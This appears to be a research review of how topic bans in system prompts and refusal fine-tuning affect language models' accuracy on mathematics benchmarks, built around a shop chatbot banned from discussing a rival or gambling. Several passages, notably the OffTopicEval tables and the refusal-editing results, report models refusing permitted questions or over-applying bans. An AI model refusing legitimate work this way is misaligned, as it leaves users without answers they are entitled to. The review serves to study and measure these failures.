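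Ten people with graduate-level training in science and technical subjects confirmed the ratings by comparing 960 pairs of answers. They weren't told which prompt produced which answer, although answers without commas are easy to spot. Their ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen. Ratings on the four criteria about information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as those on conciseness and readability, so the evaluators weren't just marking down an awkward style.

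For eight of the questions, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had GPT-4o list the factual claims in each unconstrained answer and check which ones appeared in the constrained answer. The constrained answers were 49.0% as long and contained only 49.8% of the claims, so the models had dropped content as well as padding.

However, this check doesn't account for the normal variation between answers. If you ask a model the same question twice with no ban, the second answer will also leave out some of the points in the first, but the researchers didn't measure how many. Their results suggest it may be many, because answers under the bullet-point ban kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims. The researchers read this as proof of lost content, but those answers may partly have made different points instead of fewer.

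### Judging answers singly or side by side

The size of the measured loss depends on whether the judge compares answers side by side or rates each one alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found an average drop of 23.4% when the judge compared answers side by side, but only 3.5% when it rated each one alone. For the ban on bullet points, the drop was 12.9% in side-by-side comparisons, while individual ratings showed no loss.

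A short answer can look good on its own. Asked to explain how vaccines work without using the word "the", Qwen2.5-7B wrote 55 words covering weakened microbes, antibodies and the response to a later infection. A judge who sees only this answer has nothing to compare it with, but its gaps are obvious next to the unconstrained answer, which has 402 words and seven numbered steps.

The judge also got different instructions in the two conditions, so the missing comparison can't account for the whole gap. For single answers, the instructions were to ignore formatting, and the score included clarity, on which a short answer need not score lower. For pairs, the instructions were to use the full scale and give credit for examples and structured explanation. A fair test would use the same criteria and scale and change only whether the judge sees one answer or two.

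*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of requests with many constraints, also provides evidence that ratings on an absolute scale are unreliable. Changing the judge shifted a model's score by 7.1 points on average but left the ranking of the models almost the same.

Comparing old and new answers in pairs, in random order, is a better way for the shop's owner to check whether a ban has made the chatbot's advice on shoes less useful. GSM8K doesn't need paired comparisons, because an answer such as 204 is right or wrong regardless of what the other answer was.

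### Writing freely, then rewriting

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether the models were unable to write a full answer under a ban or just didn't. They had each model answer freely and then rewrite its own answer without commas, or without "the". The figures show how much of the original length survived:

| Model | Ban in the original request | Free answer, then a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
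| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

In the vaccine example, the rewritten answer had 323 words and kept all seven steps. So the models can write long answers under these bans, although Qwen2.5-7B's answers without commas still kept only 40% of their length. The researchers call the collapse a failure of planning, meaning the model settles on a short answer at the start.

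The comparison isn't quite even, because the rewrite request told the model to stay comprehensive and the original request with the ban didn't. Some of the recovery may come from that instruction, so a company could try adding it to the system prompt before paying for a second call. The test also used only ten questions and measured length rather than quality.

As further evidence of planning, the researchers predicted the length of each answer from the model's activations before it had written anything. In five tuned models, the prediction explained 51 to 94% of the variation in length. But two-thirds of the prompts contained a ban, and those prompts led to much shorter answers. A method that only detected the ban could therefore predict much of the variation, even if the model had not planned its answer.

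Rewriting is similar to the two-call method that recovered accuracy lost when prompts asked for JSON. But this experiment included no mathematics, so it doesn't show how often a rewrite would introduce a mistake into a correct solution.

### Less detail need not mean fewer correct answers

Suppose a customer asks what a $240 item costs at 15% off. One chatbot explains what a percentage is, works out that 15% of 240 is 36, subtracts it to get 204, and adds a tip about the next sale. Another writes only "240 × 0.85 = 204." Someone judging comprehensiveness would prefer the longer answer by a wide margin, but both would be marked correct on GSM8K, which is scored on the final answer.

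A ban harms accuracy only if it removes steps that the model needs. Accuracy fell when Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to skip the written steps. A calculation may go wrong if it omits one necessary step, but an explanation of gradient descent can omit half its claims without containing an error.

The human ratings fit this distinction. Correctness fell by 6% for Mistral, 11% for Llama and 22% for Qwen, less than half as much as comprehensiveness in each case. The shorter answers were therefore less accurate, but judging them by comprehensiveness would make the loss of accuracy look more than twice as large.

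Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried three of their bans on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that includes some mathematics. On the mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B's rating for comprehensiveness rose by 3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 51%. The researchers explain that Llama's solutions are already short and formulaic and don't depend on the templates that a ban disrupts. They didn't report how many solutions were correct, so Qwen2.5-7B may have answered just as many questions correctly despite the 51% drop.

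Forbidding something in the prompt is somewhat less likely to lower a reasoning model's accuracy, because these models often work in a scratchpad where they mostly ignore rules about wording. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models on rules about language, length and form, including a ban on commas. The models obeyed 57.3% of the time when the rules applied to the final answer, but only 15.6% of the time when the rules applied to the reasoning. A ban that a model ignores in its scratchpad is less likely to remove steps from the working. It can still distract the model, since the models that Fu and colleagues tested lost accuracy even though most of them kept their reasoning separate from the answer.

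### The nearest tests to a topic ban

No published study seems to have run GSM8K, MATH or AIME with a topic ban in the prompt. The experiments above constrained words, punctuation, length, tone or method, but not topic.

The closest result comes from safety research. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) tested Self-Reminder, a prompt almost unrelated to mathematics that tells a model to answer responsibly and avoid harmful content. Adding it lowered the MATH-500 score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 92.9% to 74.5%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 85.5% to 71.8%. On MMLU, the Qwen model lost 2 points and the Llama model lost none.

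An ideal ban on harmful content would not lower MATH-500 scores, so these losses of 18 and 14 points come from the prompt. But both models are small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Fu and colleagues found that adding constraints lowered these models' scores by 17 and 23 points. A model less sensitive to added constraints might lose far less. We can't tell from the scores whether the models reasoned badly, declined some problems or put correct answers in the wrong place.

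Irrelevant system prompts can even raise scores. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts about personas, rituals or styles, and discarded any that mentioned mathematics. They tested the prompts, had the model write variations on the best ones and repeated this three times. With the best resulting prompts, Qwen3.5-27B solved 92.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 83.1% with a standard prompt asking for step-by-step thinking. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% instead of 77.0%, but two smaller models did not improve.

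The winning prompts came from nearly 100 candidates per search, so they don't show what a typical irrelevant prompt does. Still, a single irrelevant prompt can lower accuracy a lot. OLMo-3-7B's score on GSM8K fell to 14.2% with a prompt that the same search had selected for medical multiple-choice questions. A shop's system prompt contains plenty of text besides the ban, and Batorski and colleagues' results suggest that this other text could affect arithmetic more than the ban does.

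Where the irrelevant text appears probably matters too. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 65% when a school problem contained a clause irrelevant to the answer. In the soda problem from GSM8K, such a clause might be "four of the cans are slightly dented". A model may subtract those four cans because everything else in the problem is needed for the answer. A ban on discussing a rival shop contains no number to subtract and is separate from the problem, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to how much the ban would lower accuracy.

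None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models generally kept more of their accuracy in Qi and colleagues' tests, which is some reason to expect smaller losses today. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast kept less than Qwen2.5-7B did, so an owner can't assume that a strong model will stay as accurate at arithmetic when the prompt forbids something.

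## What happens when the ban is ambiguous?

Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot for betting odds on a marathon, and the owner adds a second ban to the system prompt: "Do not discuss gambling." The instruction sounds clear, but it leaves a lot open:

- Can the chatbot tell a runner not to gamble on worn-out soles, which uses the word but has nothing to do with betting?
- Can it explain what a betting shop does without recommending one?
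- Can it work out a runner's odds in a marathon that hands out places by lottery?
- Can it solve a homework problem about dice?
- If a customer writes "I won $240 at a casino, how many $80 pairs can I buy?", can it answer "three"?
- If the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad, does the ban apply there too?

Developers' prompts often leave gaps. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes a trip advisor whose detailed prompt rules out transactions but doesn't specify whether the model should warn about the weather or remind users about visas.

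OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real topic ban. The company's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins often in metaphors, so it added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

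That exception allows a problem about a farmer's chickens. It's less clear whether the model may use the pigeonhole principle, a standard counting argument, when the question doesn't mention pigeons. The instruction also covers frogs under "other animals", although it doesn't list them and OpenAI found that most of the model's uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can run a mathematics benchmark with and without it, but the post doesn't report such a test.

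### One problem, three readings

Here is a typical probability problem:

> A game at a fair costs $2. The player rolls two dice and receives $9 if they add up to 7. How much does the player lose per game on average?

Of the 36 possible rolls, 6 add up to 7, so the average prize is 9 × 6/36 = $1.50 and the average loss is $0.50. The chatbot's answer depends on how widely the model reads the ban:

| Reading | What the ban covers | Likely output | Benchmark score |
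|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The word "gambling" | The usual solution, ending in 0.50 | 1 |
| Middle | Talk of betting, but not the calculation | "9 × 6/36 = 1.50, and 2 − 1.50 = 0.50" | 1, if the model keeps every step |
| Wide | Anything about dice, stakes or chance | "I'm sorry, I can't discuss gambling." | 0 |

Under the middle reading of the ban, the model has to use the stake and the prize in its calculation without mentioning either. If it leaves out the $2 stake because paying to play is gambling, it answers 1.50 and is marked wrong.

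The reading also determines how much an ideal ban could lower the score, because Z depends on which answers comply. For this problem, Z is close to one under the narrow reading and zero under the wide one, so the 1 − Z bound ranges from almost nothing to the problem's full point. If the owner meant the wide reading, the refusal is what they asked for, but the benchmark still scores it as zero.

Running the problem ten times may not reveal the ambiguity. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. The models produced inconsistent programs 2.79 times as often as they did with complete descriptions. But on 50 to 73% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten programs behaved the same way. So even if the chatbot refuses the dice problem all ten times, the ban may still be ambiguous, and the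 model may just be interpreting it the same way each time.

A ban can go wrong in three ways. The model may break it, for instance by explaining how to bet on a marathon. It may apply the ban too widely and refuse a dice problem that the owner would have allowed. Or its answer may change on an unrelated problem, such as finding the price of three pairs of shoes.

### Breaking the ban

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more, which psychologists call ironic rebound. A prompt that bans a word usually has to name it, so researchers have looked for the same effect in language models.

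Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer, such as "A hammer is used to drive in ___". The model had to answer in one word, without using the obvious one. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt and found that the ban failed most often for words that the model was already likely to say. If the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, it appeared in 5% of answers. If it was 80% or more, the word appeared in 44%. The fitted curve is

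probability of breaking the ban = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)

where P0 is the word's probability without the ban and σ is the logistic function.

Rana also looked at the most likely answer to each prompt. The instruction had raised the banned word's probability in 27% of the cases where that answer broke the ban, and in 13% of the cases where the ban worked. In most failures, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. For words that started at 80% or more, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 90 percentage points when it worked and 19 when it failed. Some of that gap comes from how failure is defined, because a ban counts as failing only if the word stays likely.

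Rebound mattered most for words the model was unlikely to say anyway, as a rival shop's name would be in a mathematics test. In 1,004 prompts, the banned word had an original probability below 20%. The ban failed in 62 of them, where it raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points. In the other 942, it lowered the probability by an average of 2 points. Across all 1,004 prompts, the ban therefore raised the probability by an average of roughly 0.7 points.

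Rana's test is harsh because the model must give a single word and the natural one is forbidden. But a chatbot working out a discount can write many sentences that don't mention Prime Sport. Rana suggests wording a ban without naming the forbidden word, and checking finished answers when the model is strongly inclined to use that word.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine models for rebound. They wrote prompts that named a topic, banned a word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and they measured the banned word's probability afterwards. Most models showed rebound right after the ban, and it was strongest when the added text was related to the topic. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or none.

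However, their main measure compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest added texts, not after a prompt that mentions the word and allows it. A word that has just appeared may be more likely to appear again whether or not the prompt bans it, so the measure can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the mention. Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also weren't trained to follow instructions.

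In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 136 requests such as "Describe an arctic environment". They added to each request an instruction to include a concept such as a white bear, a ban on mentioning it, a ban on something unrelated, or nothing. The model mentioned the concept in 10.0% of its texts when they added nothing and in none when they banned it. They could still detect the banned concept in the model's activations, but less strongly than when they had asked for it, so they found no consistent rebound.

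The meaning of the texts did drift slightly toward the banned concept. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Ramnauth and Scassellati also say they excluded texts that broke a ban from their analyses of banned prompts. If they did this before counting mentions, their count of zero mentions was guaranteed.

The party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using several closely related words, gives better evidence on compliance. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two models describe the words on 194 Italian cards. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, at most 34% of the descriptions followed the rules, so the models were strongly inclined to use those words. When the prompt included the ban, 91.2% of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions complied. GPT-OSS-20B complied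 97.4% of the time with reasoning on and 72.2% with it off.

Candussio and colleagues' prompt explicitly banned the listed words and any word with the same root. GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning never used a listed word, and all its violations were related forms. But they didn't tell the model that the description must not contain the answer, which any human player would take for granted. When they used a mask to block the forbidden words, almost all of the remaining errors were descriptions that contained the answer.

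Compliance was much higher in Taboo than in Rana's hardest cases, probably because a description can be worded in many more ways than a one-word answer. The shop's ban should be even easier to follow in arithmetic, where the model has little reason to mention a rival or a casino.

### Applying the ban too widely

One of Candussio and colleagues' two masks matched word stems, so it sometimes blocked harmless words that shared a root with a forbidden one. The other checked each word once it was complete and backtracked only if the word broke the rules.

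With a prompt, the model itself decides how far the ban reaches. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as answering basic banking questions. They asked each assistant 50 questions that it was supposed to answer. These are the shares that some of the models answered in English:

| Model | Permitted questions answered |
|---|---|
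| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.7% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% |

GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered. The prompts in this test forbid everything outside one job, so a ban on gambling alone would probably cause fewer refusals. But the questions were easy to classify, because three people checked each one and Lei and colleagues replaced any that a checker considered out of scope. They might have replaced a dice problem under a gambling ban, and models may well refuse such borderline questions more often.

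An owner might try to prevent refusals by defining the ban more carefully. Lei and colleagues tested this by building up the system prompt one part at a time. The table shows the share of permitted questions that five models answered as the prompt grew:

| Model | Opening paragraph only | Plus role and allowed tasks | Plus forbidden tasks | Plus defenses against manipulation and a set refusal | Plus examples |
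|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4 | 95.9% | 97.7% | 97.5% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 90.6% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.0% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.1% | 77.2% | 75.4% | 72.7% | 71.8% |

Listing the allowed and forbidden tasks barely changed the average. The biggest drop, almost 6 points, came when the prompt added rules for resisting manipulation and a ready-made sentence for refusing. Examples of good answers and good refusals helped only two of the five models. With longer prompts, Mistral Small lost 19 points on permitted questions. The effect on Llama-3.3-70B was marginal, which is how Lei and colleagues describe the effect overall.

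The researchers added the parts of the prompt in a fixed order, so each part's effect may depend on what came before it. The results also vary between experiments. With the complete prompt, Qwen3-30B answered 84.6% of the permitted questions in the main experiment but only 71.2% in this one. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that a definition or examples make a model interpret the ban more narrowly. It does give some reason for caution about including a ready-made refusal, which may make the model more likely to refuse.

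Adding a reminder can make a model answer far fewer permitted questions. Lei and colleagues added a line after each question telling the model to focus on the system prompt and decide whether to answer. Gemma-3-27B then answered 37.1% of the permitted questions, down from 73.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56.6%, down from 96.7%. GPT-5's rate fell by less than a percentage point, and Mistral Small's rose by 6.5 points. Asking the model to first restate the question in its shortest form raised Gemma-3-27B's rate to 92.7% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's to 81.9%. An owner can't assume that wording that works for one model will work for another.

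*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that small open models sometimes decline a request because of a single word, so the word "casino" in a harmless arithmetic problem might cause a refusal.

A model can also answer but avoid more than the ban requires. In the Taboo experiments, Candussio and colleagues had both Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B guess the word from each description. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, the right word was among its ten most likely answers 17.0% of the time if a mask had enforced the ban during writing, and 11.3% if only the prompt had. GPT-OSS-20B's figures for the same descriptions were 8.8% and 3.6%. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model told the rules writes overly cautious descriptions with too little information. Each difference between mask and prompt is only about ten cards out of 194, so it may be partly chance.

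### Changed answers where the ban doesn't apply

A constraint may also affect a model's answers to questions where it doesn't apply. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied constraints that a question implies but doesn't state. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. For each of 100 scenarios, they also wrote a version without the constraint, such as one where the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash and so can walk.

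Seven of the 14 models scored 13 to 29 points lower when the constraint was removed, because they kept giving the answer it had required. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.6% on the original questions to 60.4% without the constraint. Two GPT-OSS models showed the opposite pattern and often overlooked constraints that did apply. The other five did about equally well with and without the constraint.

Li and colleagues then tried four kinds of prompt on ten models. They told the models to think step by step, to list what the plan requires, to break down the goal, or to imagine that something was missing. On the original questions, these prompts raised accuracy by an average of only 1 to 4 points. On the questions without the constraint, they lowered it by 38 to 46 points. The prompts made the models mention the constraint in 84 to 96% of their answers, compared with 30 to 50% before, and the models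 then usually gave the conservative answer whether or not the constraint applied.

These drops are surprisingly large, and the marking may explain part of them. A single model, Qwen3-32B, judged every answer. If it sometimes mistook a mention of the constraint for a decision to follow it, the harm would look greater than it was.

The study suggests that an obvious fix for an ambiguous ban, adding "First check whether the question involves gambling," could backfire. If a customer asked for the probability that a shuffled playlist of six songs starts with a particular one, the added check could lead the model to bring up gambling and give a guarded reply instead of 1/6. The study contains no mathematics, however, and its constraints are facts about the world, not bans. The closest evidence from mathematics is SustainScore, which fell even though the original solutions already met the added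 constraints.

### Writing test problems near the edge

A general mathematics benchmark can't show how often a model breaks a ban. GSM8K marks only the final number, so a model can earn the point for the dice problem whether or not its solution mentions bets. The chatbot's owner has to measure compliance separately, by searching the answers for forbidden words or having someone read them.

GSM8K is a much better test of whether the gambling ban changes answers to unrelated questions, because almost none of its problems involve gambling. If the score on those problems falls, comparing it with the score under the harmless control instruction can show whether the ban itself is responsible.

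For the same reason, a ban that the model applies too widely may hardly affect the score. To detect this failure, the owner needs a separate set of allowed problems that are close to the banned topic.

*SafeMath* (Basu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make such problems in large numbers. A language model rewrote the stories in about 4,000 two- and three-step GSM8K problems around subjects such as fraud and violence, keeping the numbers and the calculation. A mathematics model then tried to solve the new versions, and people checked the roughly 1,920 it got right. Keeping only solved problems makes the set easier, so a model might do worse on sensitive problems in general. The models tested, most of them specialized in mathematics, lost little accuracy from the new stories alone. The method is therefore useful for testing a ban, because the stories would be unlikely to explain a large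 drop in accuracy after the ban is added.

The shop could write pairs of problems that need the same calculation, one about gambling and one not. The dice problem might be paired with one about leaflets that cost $2 each, where one in six brings in $9. The average loss is again $0.50, without any dice or betting. Suppose the owner writes 40 such pairs. With the ban, the chatbot fails 11 gambling versions that it used to solve, solves no new ones, and does as well as before on the non-gambling versions. If the ban had no effect, the probability of that result under the exact test would be about 1 in 2,000. Because the non-gambling versions need the same arithmetic, the owner would also know that the failures come from how the model interprets the ban.

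Other benchmarks suggest two more kinds of test question. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) uses permitted requests that are related to the policy. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) includes requests that are partly allowed and partly forbidden, so refusing everything and answering everything are both wrong. A customer of the shop might ask in one message for the price of three pairs of shoes and the betting odds on Sunday's race. The chatbot should give the price and decline to give the odds, so a single question tests whether it obeys the ban and whether it applies it too widely.

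Before testing the model, the owner has to decide which of these questions the chatbot should answer. It would help to have two employees label the questions separately. If they disagree about the marathon lottery, the instruction is unclear to people as well, and the owner should add that case to the prompt.

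## Does training a model to avoid a topic lower accuracy?

Fine-tuning a model to avoid a topic changes the weights it uses for every answer, so it could affect arithmetic even in conversations with no ban in the system prompt. A ban that exists only in the system prompt has no effect once the developer deletes it.

The experiment closest to the shop's case dates from 2024. Castricato and colleagues trained two chat models, OpenHermes-7B and OpenHermes-13B, to prefer replies that steer away from a forbidden rival and back to the permitted alternative. They tested the models on pairs of rivals that weren't in the training data. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the forbidden one, and it agreed with two human annotators on 98.5% and 94.5% of 200 replies. These are the shares of replies that mentioned the rival:

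| Model | No ban in the prompt | Ban in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before the training, the ban had no effect on OpenHermes-13B. After the training, the ban cut mentions of the rival by more than half, to about GPT-4's level. Without a ban, the trained model mentioned the rival as often as before, so it had learned to obey the prompt rather than to avoid those names in general.

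Castricato and colleagues also checked whether the models had become worse at other tasks. The 13B model's rating on MT-Bench fell from 6.28 to 6.09 out of 10, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so chance could easily explain the drop. The model's average on four multiple-choice tests (MMLU and tests of common misconceptions, everyday situations and school science) rose from 61.36% to 61.75%. The 7B model improved slightly on both measures.

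Castricato and colleagues reported no separate mathematics test. MMLU and MT-Bench include some mathematics, but the published scores combine it with everything else, and a multiple-choice test scored in the usual way doesn't show whether a model can still work through a written calculation. They also don't mention including a ban in the prompts for these benchmarks, so the scores probably describe the trained model without one. The shop's chatbot would always have the ban in its prompt, and nobody has published a GSM8K score for a model trained this way with the ban in its prompt.

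Penalizing drift from the original model (β = 0.5) and training on the data only once probably helped keep the final models close to the originals. But the benchmarks compare only the finished models with the originals, so they can't show how much the penalty contributed. The penalty also measures drift only on the training conversations, which covered subjects such as sports, health and politics.

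### Training a model to refuse one category

No published study seems to have trained a model to follow a ban like the shop's and then reported its GSM8K, MATH or AIME scores. The closest is *C-Δθ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which changed the weights of chat models to make them refuse unsafe requests in one category, such as crime or legal advice, without an instruction in the prompt.

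The method first finds the weights, less than 5% of the network, that most affect whether an answer begins as a refusal. It then trains two copies of the model on the same requests, changing only those weights. One copy learns to begin by refusing and the other by complying. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives the edit, which is scaled and added to the original model. The subtraction should cancel much of what both copies learned just from being trained further.

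| Category refused | Refusals in that category, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals of harmless requests, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 4–62% | 1.2% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| Crime | 83.6% | 2.6% | 83.2% | 76.7% |
| Hate | 83.6% | 1.0% | 84.3% | 77.1% |
| Health | 51.4% | 10.8% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| Legal | 42.6% | 6.2% | 84.0% | 77.0% |
| Sexual | 63.8% | 7.2% | 83.8% | 75.7% |

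All ten edited models scored below their originals on GSM8K, by an average of 0.6 points for Llama and 1.6 for Gemma. GSM8K's school word problems contain almost nothing from these categories, so an edit that affected only those categories would have left the scores almost unchanged. The ten drops are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because all five edited versions of each model are compared with the same original score. If Gemma's original 78.2% was high by chance, all five of its edited versions look worse than they are. Kasliwal and colleagues also trained each model only once.

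The edits that caused these small losses did not fully block the topics. After the health edit, Llama still answered about half of the requests it was supposed to refuse. Kasliwal and colleagues limited the strength of each edit to keep refusals of harmless requests below 10%, or below 15% for the health and legal edits. A stricter ban would need a stronger edit, which might lower GSM8K scores further.

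The edits also increased refusals outside their target categories. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the original Llama refused 50% of the health requests, while the version edited to refuse requests about crime refused 90%. Training a chatbot to refuse questions about gambling may therefore also make it more reluctant to discuss injuries.

After the sexual-content edit, Llama's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions on things like length and format, fell from 73.9% to 65.4%, though Gemma's scores hardly changed. Following format instructions less well could also lower a model's score on MATH, where the answer has to go in a box. The effect would be less visible in these GSM8K scores, because the marking program accepted answers in a flexible format.

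### Why two studies of refusal training disagree

Research on reasoning models has found much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B to refuse harmful requests. They compared two sets of 1,000 training answers. In one set, the scratchpad contained only "I should not answer this question!" before a refusal. In the other, the model reasoned at length about the request before answering.

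| Test | Before | After bare refusals | After reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |

Huang and colleagues report average accuracy losses of 30.91% after training on bare refusals and 7.09% after training on reasoned answers, but these figures are percentage points. The model lost almost half of its original accuracy in the first case and about a ninth in the second. The average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 problems in MATH-500, so getting three fewer AIME problems right accounts for almost half of the 7.09 points. The loss on MATH-500 was 4.2 points.

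Training on reasoned answers also improved safety less than training on bare refusals. The share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 30.8% after training on reasoned answers, compared with 0.8% after training on bare refusals.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, came to a more reassuring conclusion. They trained four reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones, and found that reasoning performance was largely unaffected as long as the training answers contained some reasoning. These are some of their MATH-500 scores:

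| Model | Before | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Bare refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.0% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.8% | 56.4% | 64.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.4% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.2% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 52.2% |

Zhang and colleagues trained each of the four models separately on five kinds of answers that included reasoning. The MATH-500 score fell in 14 of the 20 runs, and the average change was a loss of 1.25 points. They based their judgment mainly on an average over MATH-500, AIME and programming problems, which hides this small decline.

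Both studies found that training a 32-billion-parameter model on bare refusals lowered its accuracy on MATH-500, to 48.8% in Huang and colleagues' study and 52.2% in Zhang and colleagues'. The studies differ mainly in how much accuracy the model still loses when the training answers contain reasoning.

The most likely explanation for the difference is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Huang and colleagues used 5 × 10^−5, ten times the rate that Zhang and colleagues recommend. When Zhang and colleagues tested different rates on their 7B model, higher rates markedly reduced its reasoning ability and made it less safe. The 100 harmless examples don't explain the difference, because reasoning scores stayed close to the original without them. The amount of safety data doesn't explain it either, because reasoning scores were similar with 100 to 2,000 examples.

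Another possible explanation is that training does less damage when the answers resemble the model's own writing. Huang and colleagues used reasoned answers from one DeepSeek model to train another, which lost only 1 point on GPQA. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rewrite the training answers in its own words, then trained it on either the original or the rewritten version. Before this training, the model scored 81.4% on MATH-500 and 81.0% on GSM8K.

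| Training answers | MATH-500, original wording | MATH-500, own wording | GSM8K, original wording | GSM8K, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusals | 10.2% | 65.6% | 26.6% | 71.1% |
| STAR-1 (reasoned) | 54.3% | 64.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| R1-ACT (reasoned) | 20.0% | 59.0% | 35.2% | 60.0% |

Training the model on refusals reworded in its own words recovered most of the accuracy lost with bare refusals. Part of that gain may come from length, because a model that restates "I should not answer this question!" may well write more than one sentence. With the reworded refusals, the model still lost 16 to 22 points on MATH-500.

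The choice of dataset alone doesn't seem to determine how much accuracy falls. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the STAR-1 answers at a high learning rate, 5 × 10^−5, and its MATH-500 score fell by 27 points. Zhang and colleagues tested a 7B DeepSeek model that other researchers had trained on STAR-1, and it scored 90.4%, only 2.6 points below the original model.

Marking errors may also exaggerate the loss of accuracy that Xie and colleagues reported. They measured a score of only 19.2% on MATH-500 for the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is implausibly low for a model that solved about two-thirds of the mixed mathematics set Qi and colleagues used. If the marking program missed correct answers from that model, it may also have missed some from the fine-tuned models.

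*Beyond SFT* (2025) also finds that the effect of supervised safety training on MATH-500 and AIME scores depends on the dataset, and recommends reinforcement learning instead. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely, so the training text is always the model's own writing.

The most useful result for the shop is that bare refusals are the riskiest training data in these studies for a reasoning model. An owner who wants a chatbot to stop talking about Prime Sport might naturally write a thousand copies of "I'm sorry, I can't discuss that." Castricato and colleagues instead used full replies that still helped the customer, which may be one reason their models lost so little accuracy.

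### How learning a ban can damage arithmetic

Learning a new task can make a model worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the tasks share weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, and a training step that teaches it to avoid a topic changes them by (3, −1), while a change of (0, 1) would improve arithmetic. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1. Because the result is negative, the step makes arithmetic worse. If the result were zero, the step would not affect arithmetic.

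Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use this product to describe the damage from safety training. For small steps,

change in mathematics performance ≈ η × (ban step · mathematics step)

where η is the learning rate. The error in this approximation grows with η², so at a high learning rate a step can do damage that the product doesn't predict.

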